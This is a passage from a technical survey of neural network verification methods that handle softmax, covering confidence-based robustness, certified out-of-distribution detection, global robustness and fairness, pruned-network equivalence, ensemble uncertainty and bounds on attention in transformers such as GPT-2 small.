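### Results on 8,870 benchmarks

The experiments start from 458 networks and property files used in VNN-COMP: 90 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 305 for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes), 45 for German traffic signs and 18 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Repeating these with different properties and thresholds produced 8,870 benchmarks. The largest network has 138 million parameters.

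Afzal and colleagues compared their added layers with a direct encoding of the same properties as Marabou constraints. They used only the MNIST networks, which have between 512 and 1,536 ReLUs, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger problems. Marabou performed better with the added layers than with the direct encoding, which is evidence for encoding the properties as layers. α,β-CROWN with the added layers performed better still, but that result also reflects the strength of α,β-CROWN. The two encodings could not be compared within α,β-CROWN because it has no interface for the direct one.

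Adding a confidence threshold often made verification easier. On MNIST, 10% of the ordinary robustness queries timed out, but none of the relaxed queries did once the threshold was above 80%. A higher threshold leaves fewer possible counterexamples, so fast bounds settle more queries. Top-k properties require more comparisons and were harder to verify on CIFAR-10, where timeouts rose from 13% for ordinary robustness to 41% when the top two classes had to stay the same.

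On ImageNet, 11 of the 18 queries timed out at every threshold. Another query had a counterexample under ordinary robustness, timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80%, and became provable at 90%.

At every confidence threshold up to 98%, the traffic-sign networks had 42 failures, 3 timeouts and no proofs. Ignoring low-confidence mistakes did not help because the networks made mistakes with high confidence. In one case, a perturbation of 5/255 caused a network to classify an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence.

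Some of the MNIST results are harder to interpret because the linear margins are a poor fit for low confidences. Afzal and colleagues give the confidences of two digit images, 23.56% and 23.18%. To prove that the first stays above 20%, the sufficient condition requires a margin of ln 2.25, about 0.811, over every rival class, so no rival may have more than 23.56/2.25, or about 10.5%. The nine rivals share 76.44%, an average of 8.5% each, so even the original image fails the condition unless they share it almost evenly. Afzal and colleagues found no proofs of strong robustness on MNIST when the required confidence was above 15%, except for images that were exempt because their own confidence was too low. Some of these failures may come from the approximation.

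The smoothness results have the same problem. If the confidence for the 23.56% image may rise by at most 25 points, it must stay at or below 48.56%. Because this ceiling is below 50%, the linear condition requires another class to score higher than the predicted one, so even the unperturbed image fails. Afzal and colleagues report that almost 99% of the MNIST problems fail smoothness and conclude that the networks are highly unsmooth. But for images like this one and limits of 25 points or less, their formulas would report a failure for any network. They also say that they saw no erroneous counterexamples, but they say this about the added layers and may not be including the softmax approximation.

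### Bounds that use every margin

A verifier can avoid most of this loss by bounding each margin separately. Suppose it has proved that z_t − zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ for every rival j. Since p_t increases with each margin,

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lⱼ)) ≤ p_t ≤ 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−uⱼ))

Wei and colleagues give these as their basic constant bounds on softmax. The verifier only has to bound linear functions of the logits, and a few lines of code can then calculate the exponentials.

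For example, suppose class t leads one of its nine rivals by at least 2.5 and each of the others by at least 6. The sum is at most 0.082 + 8 × 0.0025, or about 0.102. This is below 0.111, so the confidence is above 90%. The single-margin test would require a lead of 4.394 over each of the nine.

These bounds can still be loose, because the margins may reach their lowest values at different inputs. Suppose a network with three classes has margins of 2 + 2h and 4 − 2h, for h between 0 and 1. Each margin can fall to 2, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.787. But when one margin is 2, the other is 4, and the true minimum confidence is 0.867.

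Splitting the range of h closes this gap. The lower bound rises to 0.844 with two halves and to 0.858 with four quarters, which is enough to prove that the confidence stays above 85%. In general, splitting works if the true minimum is strictly above the threshold and the bounds on the margins approach the true values as the pieces shrink. If the minimum equals the threshold, the search may never finish. For an image with thousands of inputs, the number of pieces may also be far too large in practice.

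If a single linear condition is false at an actual input, splitting the input region cannot make it provable. For three classes and a threshold of 85%, a top margin of ln(2 × 0.85/0.15), about 2.428, is sufficient. At h = 0, the confidence is 0.867, which is above the threshold, but the top margin is 2, so the test fails on every piece containing that point, however small.

Changing the linear condition from piece to piece does help. The sufficient condition above gives every rival an equal share of the allowance 1/τ − 1, but any positive shares wⱼ that sum to 1 also work, provided each margin is at least ln(τ / ((1 − τ)wⱼ)). In the example, giving 80% of the allowance to the first rival requires margins of at least 1.958 and 3.344, which hold for h up to 0.3. Equal shares work from 0.3 to 0.7, and giving 80% to the second rival works for the rest of the range. Splitting the range of h into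 these three pieces therefore proves the floor using only linear conditions.

### Certified ceilings for unfamiliar images

Researchers proved upper bounds on confidence before most of this work on general properties. A classifier may give a confident answer to an image that belongs to none of its classes. If its confidence on such images is reliably low, the system can detect them and ask a person for help. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) aimed to guarantee low confidence on an unfamiliar image and on every image within a small distance of it.

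Their method carries an interval for each neuron through the network and uses a folded last layer to bound every difference between two logits. The upper bound from the previous section then limits the probability of each class, and the largest of these limits is an upper bound on the confidence. They also trained networks to make this bound low. Training on it directly was numerically unstable, so they used a simpler bound. With K classes, if no logit exceeds another by more than a, the confidence is at most exp(a)/K. For ten classes and a = 0.8, this gives 22.3%, while the true maximum is 19.8%.

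In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 received a picture of a chimpanzee, which is not one of its classes. The method proved that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 could not raise the network's confidence in any class to 22.7%. With ten classes, the confidence in the most likely class is always at least 10%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured detection over whole datasets by the probability that a familiar image receives higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The guaranteed version of this score replaces the network's confidence on each unfamiliar image with its proven upper bound. Ordinary networks scored 0%. A network trained with the new method to read house numbers scored between 97.3% and 99.8% on four kinds of unfamiliar images. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.

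The guarantees were weaker when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 network that matched the 90.1% accuracy of ordinary training had a guaranteed score of 42.3% against the related dataset CIFAR-100. A digit classifier had a guaranteed score of 3.3% against handwritten letters, compared with 99.0% without perturbations. The perturbations in the digit experiment were large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

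Training for certified robustness on familiar images usually reduces accuracy much more than the training Bitterwolf and colleagues use. As an example of the former, they cite an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network with 71.2% accuracy. Their training requires low confidence only around unfamiliar images, so it conflicts less with learning the classes. A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), reports certified upper bounds on confidence with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance. Its method also prevents confidence from growing on inputs far from the training data.

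## Properties that compare probabilities across inputs, networks or ensemble members

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks that perform the same task into one prediction. A common method averages the members' probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. The average depends on the sizes of each member's probabilities as well as their order, so the output softmax matters even when the property concerns only the predicted class.

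Suppose three members each choose between two classes, and their margins for class 1 over class 2 are 10, −2 and −2. The mean margin is 2, so averaging the logits selects class 1. The members' probabilities for class 1 are about 0.99995, 0.119 and 0.119, which average about 0.41, so averaging the probabilities selects class 2. Raising the first margin from 10 to 100 would raise the mean margin to 32 but leave the average probability at about 0.41, because softmax is almost flat at large margins. A verifier that averages logits could therefore wrongly certify that an ensemble that averages probabilities predicts class 1.

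The verifier can still leave out softmax if every member ranks the same class first on the whole input set, since that class then also has the highest average. It can also do so if the program takes a majority vote, which uses only each member's top class. Otherwise, the verifier has to bound the probabilities. If a perturbation can move each margin in the example by up to 0.5, the average probability of class 1 is at most 0.455, which proves that class 2 always wins. A bound above 0.5 would be inconclusive, since the three margins may peak at different inputs.

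### Robustness for every pair of nearby inputs

The robustness properties in earlier sections concern changes to one chosen image. Global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs, including inputs that nobody has collected. Its simplest version requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to receive the same class. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that this forces the network to assign the same class to every input. Any two inputs can be linked by a chain of inputs, each within ε of the next, and the class cannot change anywhere along the chain. A network that uses more than one class therefore violates the property at the boundaries between classes.

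Boetius and Leue describe two ways to repair the definition. One limits how much the outputs may change between nearby inputs, instead of requiring the same class. The other gives the network an extra class that marks an input as non-robust, and exempts inputs assigned to that class.

Athavale and colleagues use confidence instead. If the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold κ, every input within the tolerance must receive the same class. The class may change at a boundary as long as the network's confidence is low on both sides. This guarantees that, while the system is running, no perturbation within the tolerance can have changed an answer with confidence above κ. The network may still be wrong about both the original and the perturbed input.

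The same definition covers a form of fairness in which the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and their other attributes differ only within the tolerance.

### Verifying two copies of the network

To check such a property, Athavale and colleagues build a network that contains two copies of the original and takes a pair of inputs. Linear constraints keep the inputs close. A counterexample is a pair for which the first copy chooses a class with confidence above κ and the second copy ranks another class above it. Only the condition on the first copy depends on the size of a probability.

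Their approximation of softmax uses the two top-margin bounds from the previous section, with 35 linear pieces in place of the sigmoid, each accurate to within 0.005. With n classes and a top margin of m, the gap between the two bounds is widest when exp(−m) = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

The linear pieces add at most 0.01 to the error. The rest of the error is 0 for two classes, 0.172 for three, 0.333 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, the user runs the check at κ minus the error. The soundness theorem also requires the approximated confidence to be above 0.5, so with ten classes the method cannot certify any threshold below 100%. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit it to networks with two to five outputs.

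They tested it on four ReLU networks with up to 50 neurons. For a network that rates credit applicants as good or bad risks, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for the largest input distances tested. A property that holds at one threshold also holds at every higher one, so binary search can find the lowest threshold that works. For the credit network, the search took 45 seconds and returned 0.75, to the nearest 0.05.

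The other three networks predict income, success in the bar exam and whether a defendant will reoffend. Athavale and colleagues report that all three are robust at confidences above 0.5, with proofs that took 50 seconds or less. The income and bar exam networks have only two classes, so every input except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5. At that threshold, the property is therefore almost the same as the unrestricted one, which only a network that never changes its answer can satisfy. Counting how often each network predicts each class would show whether these proofs are for networks that almost always give the same answer.

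The credit network passed the fairness check for both gender and age at a threshold of 0.5. The reoffending network, which has three classes, had counterexamples for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, the verifier reported counterexamples at 0.5 and 0.99 and a proof at 0.999. The proof took almost three hours.

A reported counterexample may be false because of the softmax approximation. Marabou itself is complete for piecewise-linear constraints and adds no false ones. The violation is real if the original network, run on the pair, gives the first input a confidence above κ and puts the two inputs in different classes. For ethnicity, this true confidence was 96.9%. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the network is unfair at thresholds below 96.9% and fair above 99.9%, and they leave the range between undecided. They also treat their two-class results as free of approximation error,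 although the linear pieces can contribute an error of up to 0.01. An error of that size hardly affects a search to the nearest 0.05 but would matter for a threshold of 99.9%.

The property can also hold trivially, because no input meets its condition if the network's confidence never exceeds κ. One real input with confidence above κ rules this out. TwoSAFE, the tool in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), does a lightweight version of this check using the centres of the regions it computes.

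TwoSAFE also supports a symmetric property, which counts a change of class as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. It could prove this property in some settings where the one-sided property remained inconclusive. The guarantee is weaker because when a running system reports "stop sign" with high confidence, the unperturbed image might still have received another label with low confidence. On benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance, activity recognition and particle physics, TwoSAFE proved properties for which the baseline timed out or returned false counterexamples caused by its coarse softmax approximation.

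### Comparing a network with its replacement

After pruning a network, which means removing some of its weights to make it smaller or faster, engineers often need to know whether it still behaves like the original. Requiring both networks to choose the same class on every input is usually too strict, because pruning shifts the decision boundaries. Teuber and colleagues require agreement only on inputs where the original network's confidence is at least δ, with δ ≥ 0.5, regardless of the pruned network's confidence.

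Confidence is part of the property's condition, so a sound check must include every input that might meet that condition. Their tool, VeryDiff, therefore uses the necessary condition from the previous section, that the original network's top margin is at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). This also admits some inputs whose confidence is below δ. The table compares the largest possible shortfall below δ with the error of Athavale and colleagues' method, ignoring the error from the linear pieces.

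| Classes | Earlier method, any threshold | VeryDiff, δ = 90% | VeryDiff, δ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.490 |

VeryDiff's error approaches zero as the threshold δ approaches 1. For 100 classes, the error is still close to its maximum at δ = 0.9, so the improvement there is negligible.

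VeryDiff analyzes both networks layer by layer and also bounds the difference between them directly. This is more precise than bounding each network separately when their weights are similar. Suppose δ is 90%, so the original network's margin is at least 2.197. If pruning changes that margin by at most 2, the new margin is at least 0.197 and the class stays the same. Without a confidence requirement, the original margin could be close to zero, and a tiny change might reverse it. Bounds on the difference therefore do not help to prove ordinary agreement, and in the experiments computing them only slowed those proofs down.

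For each pair of classes, VeryDiff uses linear programming to find the largest lead that the wrong class could have in the new network. If no lead is positive, the networks agree wherever the confidence requirement applies. Otherwise, VeryDiff tests the suspected counterexample on the actual networks and splits the input region if the counterexample is spurious.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that classify jets, sprays of particles produced at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must run in real time, which makes pruning attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, with a median speedup of 324.5×.

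That median covers only queries that both tools solved, so it comes from at most 18 cases. The second network in each pair was a pruned and retrained copy of the first, which suits a method based on differences. The comparison also left out the search for counterexamples, because α,β-CROWN was better at it in other tests. α,β-CROWN provided guarantees for only ten of the networks. For three of those, neither tool could prove agreement at any threshold lower than 1 − 10⁻⁷. That threshold requires the original network to have a margin of about 16.1, so the proof covers very little of the network's ordinary behaviour.

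VeryDiff is incomplete, so a timeout neither proves nor disproves the property. Disproving it requires an actual input on which the original network has confidence of at least δ and the new network chooses another class.

### Uncertainty scores for ensembles

An ensemble's probabilities can become much less reliable even when its predicted class stays the same. Wei and colleagues bound this loss of reliability using two standard scores, where lower is better. The negative log-likelihood is −ln p_y, where p_y is the average probability of the correct class. The Brier score is (1 − p_y)² plus the squares of the other classes' probabilities. If class 1 is correct in the three-member example, the negative log-likelihood is about 0.885 and the Brier score is about 0.690.

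The verifier maximizes the score over all perturbations of an image. It gives every ensemble member the same perturbed image, relaxes the ReLUs, and bounds each member's probabilities with convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on softmax. It then averages the probabilities across members. For the log-likelihood, the verifier only needs to minimize p_y. The Brier score is hard to maximize because it is convex, so the verifier replaces each square with its chord.

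Wei and colleagues applied this to ensembles of five networks. The networks in the smaller MNIST ensemble had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and were about 94.5% accurate. Those in the larger one had three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and were about 98% accurate after adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data. The CIFAR-10 networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and were between 28% and 43% accurate. The table gives average scores for perturbations of up to 4/256 per pixel value. The attack used gradients to search for perturbations that worsen the score, and its results for the two MNIST ensembles are scores that perturbations can cause.

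| Ensemble and score | Original images | Attack | Bound with earlier linear softmax bounds | Best bound with new softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST, log-likelihood | 0.105 | 0.407 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
| Small MNIST, Brier | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.417 | 0.403 |
| Large MNIST, log-likelihood | 0.0150 | 0.0252 | 0.0339 | 0.0326 |
| Large MNIST, Brier | 0.0037 | 0.0085 | 0.0142 | 0.0135 |
| CIFAR-10, log-likelihood | 1.538 | – | 3.087 | 2.940 |
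| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.690 | – | 1.367 | 1.324 |

The new softmax bounds improved every result, but only slightly, and they increased the average time per MNIST image from about 11 seconds to 92 seconds with a general-purpose solver. For the small MNIST ensemble, the true worst log-likelihood lies between 0.407 and 0.690, so this method could neither prove nor disprove that it stays below 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the bound of 2.940 is worse than the score for giving all ten classes equal probability (ln 10, about 2.303).

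Wei and colleagues also analysed the members separately, which allows each one to receive a different perturbed image. This took roughly half the time, and the best log-likelihood bound for the small MNIST ensemble rose only from 0.690 to 0.712. Requiring all members to share the same input therefore made little difference to the bound here. Much of the remaining gap may come from the ReLU relaxation, or from an attack that missed worse perturbations.

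### Random networks and uncertain inputs

Some networks are random even after training. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. A Monte Carlo dropout network switches off random neurons at each prediction. Both average the softmax outputs over many random draws, like an ensemble with a very large or infinite number of members. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) therefore states robustness as the requirement that the correct class's expected softmax output be at least as large as every other class's. Using expected logits instead could give the wrong class, as in the three-member example.

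The framework also allows random inputs. For example, sensor noise may have known limits but an unknown distribution. The verifier must then prove the property for every distribution in a set.

Earlier work on Bayesian networks bounded the probability that a single draw of the weights is safe on every input in the set. Berrada and colleagues' requirement is less strict and closer to how people use these networks. If two equally likely draws each fail on a different input, neither is safe on the whole set, but the average of their predictions may still be correct on every input.

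A simple verifier could bound the output for every possible draw, but these bounds don't account for how likely each draw is. If a random network picks one of the three members in the earlier example with equal probability, class 1's probability can be as high as 0.99995 in one draw, while its expected value is 0.41.

Berrada and colleagues instead treat the distribution of activations at each layer as an unknown, constrained to follow from the distribution at the layer before. They replace these constraints with penalty functions, which splits the problem into a separate maximization for each layer. The sum of the maxima is an upper bound on how far the network can violate the property. Any penalties give a valid bound, and gradient descent adjusts them to make it smaller. For properties based on an expected value, the best penalties make the bound exact, but finding them is generally intractable.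 Most of the experiments use linear penalties.

Softmax appears only in the last maximization. With a linear penalty, the method solves this maximization exactly in time proportional to 3ᵈ, where d is the number of classes. For ten classes, 3ᵈ is 59,049, and a cluster of processors can finish the work in milliseconds, but the approach is impractical for 1,000 classes.

The tests used networks trained without regard for verification. For a Bayesian digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, bound propagation gave a certified rate of 60.2% under perturbations of 0.025 and took about 16 seconds. The extra computation raised the rate to 74.6% but took about 522 seconds.

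Berrada and colleagues used the same kind of guaranteed detection score as Bitterwolf and colleagues for a large dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images. For perturbations of 0.001, bound propagation gave a score of 0%, while their method gave 29.5%. The score under attack was 67.4%, so the guarantee was still loose.

In another experiment, a digit classifier was given handwritten letters with random noise added. The guaranteed score was 5.4% when calculated using only the limits on the noise, and 23.2% when also using a condition that makes large noise values unlikely. The second guarantee depends on the real noise satisfying that condition.

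The method requires every random quantity to have a bounded range. Normally distributed weights are unbounded, so the experiments truncate them at three standard deviations, and the guarantees apply to the truncated networks. If the final bound is above zero, the result is "unknown", because the penalties or the bounds on the activations may be too loose. Confirming a violation is also harder than for an ordinary network, because repeated runs on a suspected counterexample only estimate the expected probabilities and so give statistical evidence of a failure rather than a proof.

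## Why the softmax inside attention cannot be dropped

A verifier can drop the output softmax when the property depends only on the ranking of the logits. It must still account for the softmax inside attention, even when the property concerns only the predicted class, because a head's output depends on the size of the attention weights as well as their ranking. Suppose a head reads two positions whose values are 0 and 10. Attention weights of (0.6, 0.4) give an output of 4, and weights of (0.9, 0.1) give an output of 1. The first position ranks higher in both cases, but the prediction changes if a later layer predicts one class for outputs above 2 and another for outputs below 2.

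The raw scores cannot replace the attention weights either. The scores (0.405, 0) and (10.405, 10) both give weights of about (0.6, 0.4), because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Weighting the values by the raw scores would give 0 in the first case and 100 in the second.

A verifier must therefore deal with the attention softmax, but the softmax may not be what makes attention hard to verify. A head also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Ataei separates these effects for a single head with fixed trained matrices. The vector at each position may vary within a given set, and the task is to find the largest value of a chosen linear function of the head's output. In the small examples below, the values are single numbers, so the task is to find the head's largest output.

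### The output is a weighted average

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head's output is a weighted average of the values and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If the values are 0 and 10, for example, no change to the scores can push the output below 0 or above 10. A verifier can therefore use this bound without analysing the scores. Some replacements for softmax lack this property.

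Averaging also limits the effect of a loose relaxation. Suppose the relaxation gives one position 0.01 more weight than the exponential allows, and normalization subtracts this amount from all positions in proportion to their true weights. Ataei shows that the output then changes by 0.01 times the difference between that position's value and the average. Only positions with above-average values can therefore loosen an upper bound. In the trained heads he studied, most of the looseness was at positions with small weights and low values, where it had little effect.

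### Softmax does not become more sensitive with more positions

Suppose each score can move by at most 0.1, so the difference between any two scores can move by at most 0.2. Ataei proves that the absolute changes in the attention weights then sum to at most half that difference, or 0.1, for any number of positions. The positions that gain weight gain at most 0.05 in total, and the others lose the same amount. If the values are fixed and lie between 0 and 10, the output can therefore move by at most 0.5. This bound is nearly exact for two positions with equal scores and values of 0 and 10, where the largest change is 0.498.

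This is because the attention weights have a fixed sum. If the scores change by small amounts uⱼ, the weight aⱼ changes by about aⱼ(uⱼ − ū), where ū is the attention-weighted average of these changes. A position gains weight only if its score change exceeds this average. Adding positions divides the same total weight among more terms, so the total size of the weight changes does not grow.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that this constant is 1/2 for softmax under every ℓp norm. These norms measure the size of a change, and they include the sum of absolute changes, ordinary distance and the largest single change. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had reported 1/4. The constant cannot be lowered below 1/2. When two of ten scores are 0 and the rest are −20, a small change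 to the scores in the right direction changes the weights by 0.49999995 times as much.

These results cover only the step from scores to weights. The whole attention layer can be far more sensitive. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. A head whose inputs are single numbers shows why. Suppose the query, key and value at each position all equal the input there, and the inputs are 0, r and −r. At the position with input 0, every score is 0, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If that input rises to a small number x, the output rises by about (2r²/3 + 1/3)x, which is 67x when r is 10 and 6,667x when r is 100.

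The softmax is the same in both cases. One factor of r comes from multiplying the query by the keys, and the other from multiplying the weights by the values.

A verification query limits the inputs, so the constant is finite, but it depends on how large the inputs can be and how long the sequence is. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the length on real text, so a text 16 times longer would about double it. On data built to be a worst case, it grew like the square root of the length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also describes bounds for attention that grow with sequence length and input size.

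### With a fixed query, the exact worst case is computable

Suppose the perturbation leaves the query's own position unchanged. Each score then depends on only one varying vector, and so does each value. The head's output is

(the sum of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ))

Multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, shows that the output exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) is positive. Each term depends on a different position, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results. Some allowed input gives an output above λ if and only if this total is positive. The verifier can then find the worst case to any desired accuracy by repeatedly halving the range of λ.

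For example, suppose one position has score 0 and value 0, and another has score t and value 4 − 2t, where t can vary between −1 and 1. The test quantity is exp(t)(4 − 2t − λ) − λ. Its maximum is about 2.30 for λ = 1 and −1.79 for λ = 3, so the largest possible output lies between 1 and 3. At λ = 2 the maximum is exactly 0, reached at t = 0, so the largest possible output is 2.

A verifier that keeps only separate intervals for the score, [−1, 1], and the value, [2, 6], does much worse here. It multiplies the largest weight, 0.731, by the largest value, 6, and gets an upper bound of 4.39, more than twice the true maximum. The bound is loose because the weight is largest at t = 1, where the value is only 2.

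Ataei proves that the exact method takes polynomial time when the vectors vary in boxes or ellipsoids. For each position, the possible pairs of score and value form a polygon or a filled ellipse, and the largest term lies on its boundary. On an ellipse, the verifier has to compare at most five points. The method also returns an input that reaches the maximum, so it finds the strongest attack as well as the bound.

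Lists of allowed substitutions, such as synonyms for each word, are also manageable, even if the query can change. A sentence with 20 positions and ten candidates for each has 10²⁰ possible inputs. The verifier can fix each of the ten candidate queries in turn and solve the resulting problem exactly, computing about 1,900 scores in total.

### With a varying query, two positions are enough for NP-hardness

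If the query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a head that reads only two positions. Ataei's proof constructs an attention head for which finding the worst case would solve the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a set of points, some of them linked, into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

A simplified version of the construction works as follows. Let the key contain one number kᵢ for each point, and the query one number q_e for each link e. All of them can vary between −1 and 1. Choose the head's matrices so that the score is proportional to the sum, over all links, of

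q_e × (kᵢ − kⱼ)

where i and j are the points that link e joins. For any key, the best query sets each q_e to 1 or −1, whichever makes its term positive. Each link then contributes the distance between kᵢ and kⱼ. The sum of these distances is a convex function of the key, so it is largest at a corner of the box, where every kᵢ is 1 or −1.

The signs divide the points into two groups. A link contributes 2 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the largest sum is twice the maximum cut. For the triangle, the largest sum is 4.

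To complete the head, give the query's own position a score of 0 and a value of 0, and give the key's position a fixed value of 1. The output is then the key's attention weight, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the score above. This weight increases with s, so the largest output occurs at the largest score. An efficient algorithm for the head's worst case would therefore solve maximum cut efficiently, and no such algorithm is known. Ataei's own proof uses a matrix with two query entries per link, taken from Alon and Naor's *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality*.

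In this construction, softmax only converts the largest score into the largest output. The problem is hard only because the query and the key must be chosen together. If the query were fixed, the score would be a linear function of the key, and the sign of each coefficient would determine the best kᵢ.

Approximating the worst case can be hard too. Ataei considers attention heads with two positions, where only one score varies, over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's full range.

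These results concern the hardest cases. The head has only two positions, but its vectors must grow with the number of links and points. The proofs also rely on the corners of boxes. If the two vectors vary in balls centred on zero and the values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute. The complexity for balls is unknown when there are more positions or the values vary.

### Why the two explanations are compatible

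Ataei blames the products and *Vertex-Softmax* blames softmax, but they address different problems. Ataei's theorems are about the effort needed to find an exact worst case over the input set. *Vertex-Softmax* addresses the precision that existing verifiers lose because they relax softmax more loosely than necessary. A verifier can lose a lot of precision at softmax even though that step is easy to solve exactly. With fixed values and an interval for each score, sorting the values is enough to find the worst case.

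*Vertex-Softmax* also proves that its bound is the tightest possible from score intervals alone. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores vary together or with the values. The example with a true maximum of 2 and an interval bound of 4.39 shows how loose the bound can be without that information.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested a tighter method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. It introduces a variable for each product of two varying quantities and puts these variables in one large matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that the true products always satisfy. The method represents the lower side of the exponential exactly and bounds the upper side with a chord. It produces a certificate, a number that the head's output provably cannot exceed in the chosen direction.

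The inputs were five plain sentences of 19 to 22 tokens, such as one about a baker opening a shop. Ataei perturbed the vectors that each head reads after layer normalization, not the words themselves. Each vector could move within a ball whose radius was a small percentage of the vector's length. The certificate bounded each head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output.

With the query fixed, the reference was the true worst case, which the exact method found in a median of 0.13 seconds per case. With the query varying, the reference was the highest output that repeated local searches could find. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeded the reference, as a percentage of the output's range under the perturbation. All rows are for heads reading five positions. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them.

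| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The certificate was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The factor was about four with a fixed query and grew with the radius when the query varied. For a varying query, if the searches missed a worse input, the true errors are smaller than the table shows and the certificate's relative advantage is larger.

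This precision makes the certificate slower to compute. It took a median of 10 seconds per case with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN. The time also rises quickly as the context grows, with a median of 382 seconds at the thirteenth position.

More optimization did not help α-CROWN, as running it for between 20 and 500 steps changed the median ratio between its error and the certificate's by less than 0.1%. Ataei attributes this to bound propagation bounding each operation separately and adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. Layer normalization, for example, computes the variance of 768 numbers. Within a ball, one number can move by the full radius only if the others stay still. Bounding each square separately lets them all move by the full radius at once, which overstates this part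 of the variance 767 times.

### From one head to a whole model

The experiment does not verify GPT-2 small. A bound on one head's output does not prove that the model predicts the same next word, because later blocks transform that output and combine it with the outputs of other heads. The perturbations are also applied to the head's normalized inputs, so they do not correspond directly to changes in the text. Even for a single head, the perturbations had to be small. When the query varies, the certificate's most accurate regime ends at a radius of about 0.4%.

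Errors can grow much larger when a verifier moves beyond a single head. Ataei also examined how far whole GPT-2 blocks depart from their linear approximations. Adding up each operation's separate worst case overestimated the true second-order maximum by a median factor of 140.

Questions about complete transformers can be even harder in theory. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard it is to decide whether a transformer encoder has an input that satisfies a given condition. No algorithm can always decide this for the idealized encoders common in theoretical work. Limiting the arithmetic to a fixed number of bits makes the problem decidable, but in some settings it is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, a class that provably includes problems requiring exponential time.

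A verifier can keep softmax and bound it, or the network's designer can replace it with a function that is easier to encode. Replacing it does not remove the products. For two positions with scores s and 0, where s is between −1 and 1, sparsemax gives the first position a weight of (1 + s)/2. This weight increases with s, as it does under softmax, so the maximum cut construction also works for sparsemax, and finding the exact worst case remains NP-hard when the query and key both vary in boxes.

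## Bounding the attention softmax without changing the network

A verifier that keeps softmax has to bound the attention weights over all the scores that a perturbation can produce. It usually starts with an interval for each score, which it gets by propagating bounds through the products of queries and keys. The methods below differ in how much precision they lose in going from those intervals to a bound on the head's output.

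The same small example works for all of them. A head attends to three positions with fixed values of 1, 0 and −1, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The output is a₁ − a₃, the first attention weight minus the third, and the task is to find a lower bound on it.

### A separate interval for each weight

An attention weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Its lowest value therefore comes from its own lowest score and the others' highest scores, and its highest value from the reverse. If each score sⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, then

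exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + the sum of exp(uₖ) over the others) ≤ aⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + the sum of exp(lₖ) over the others)

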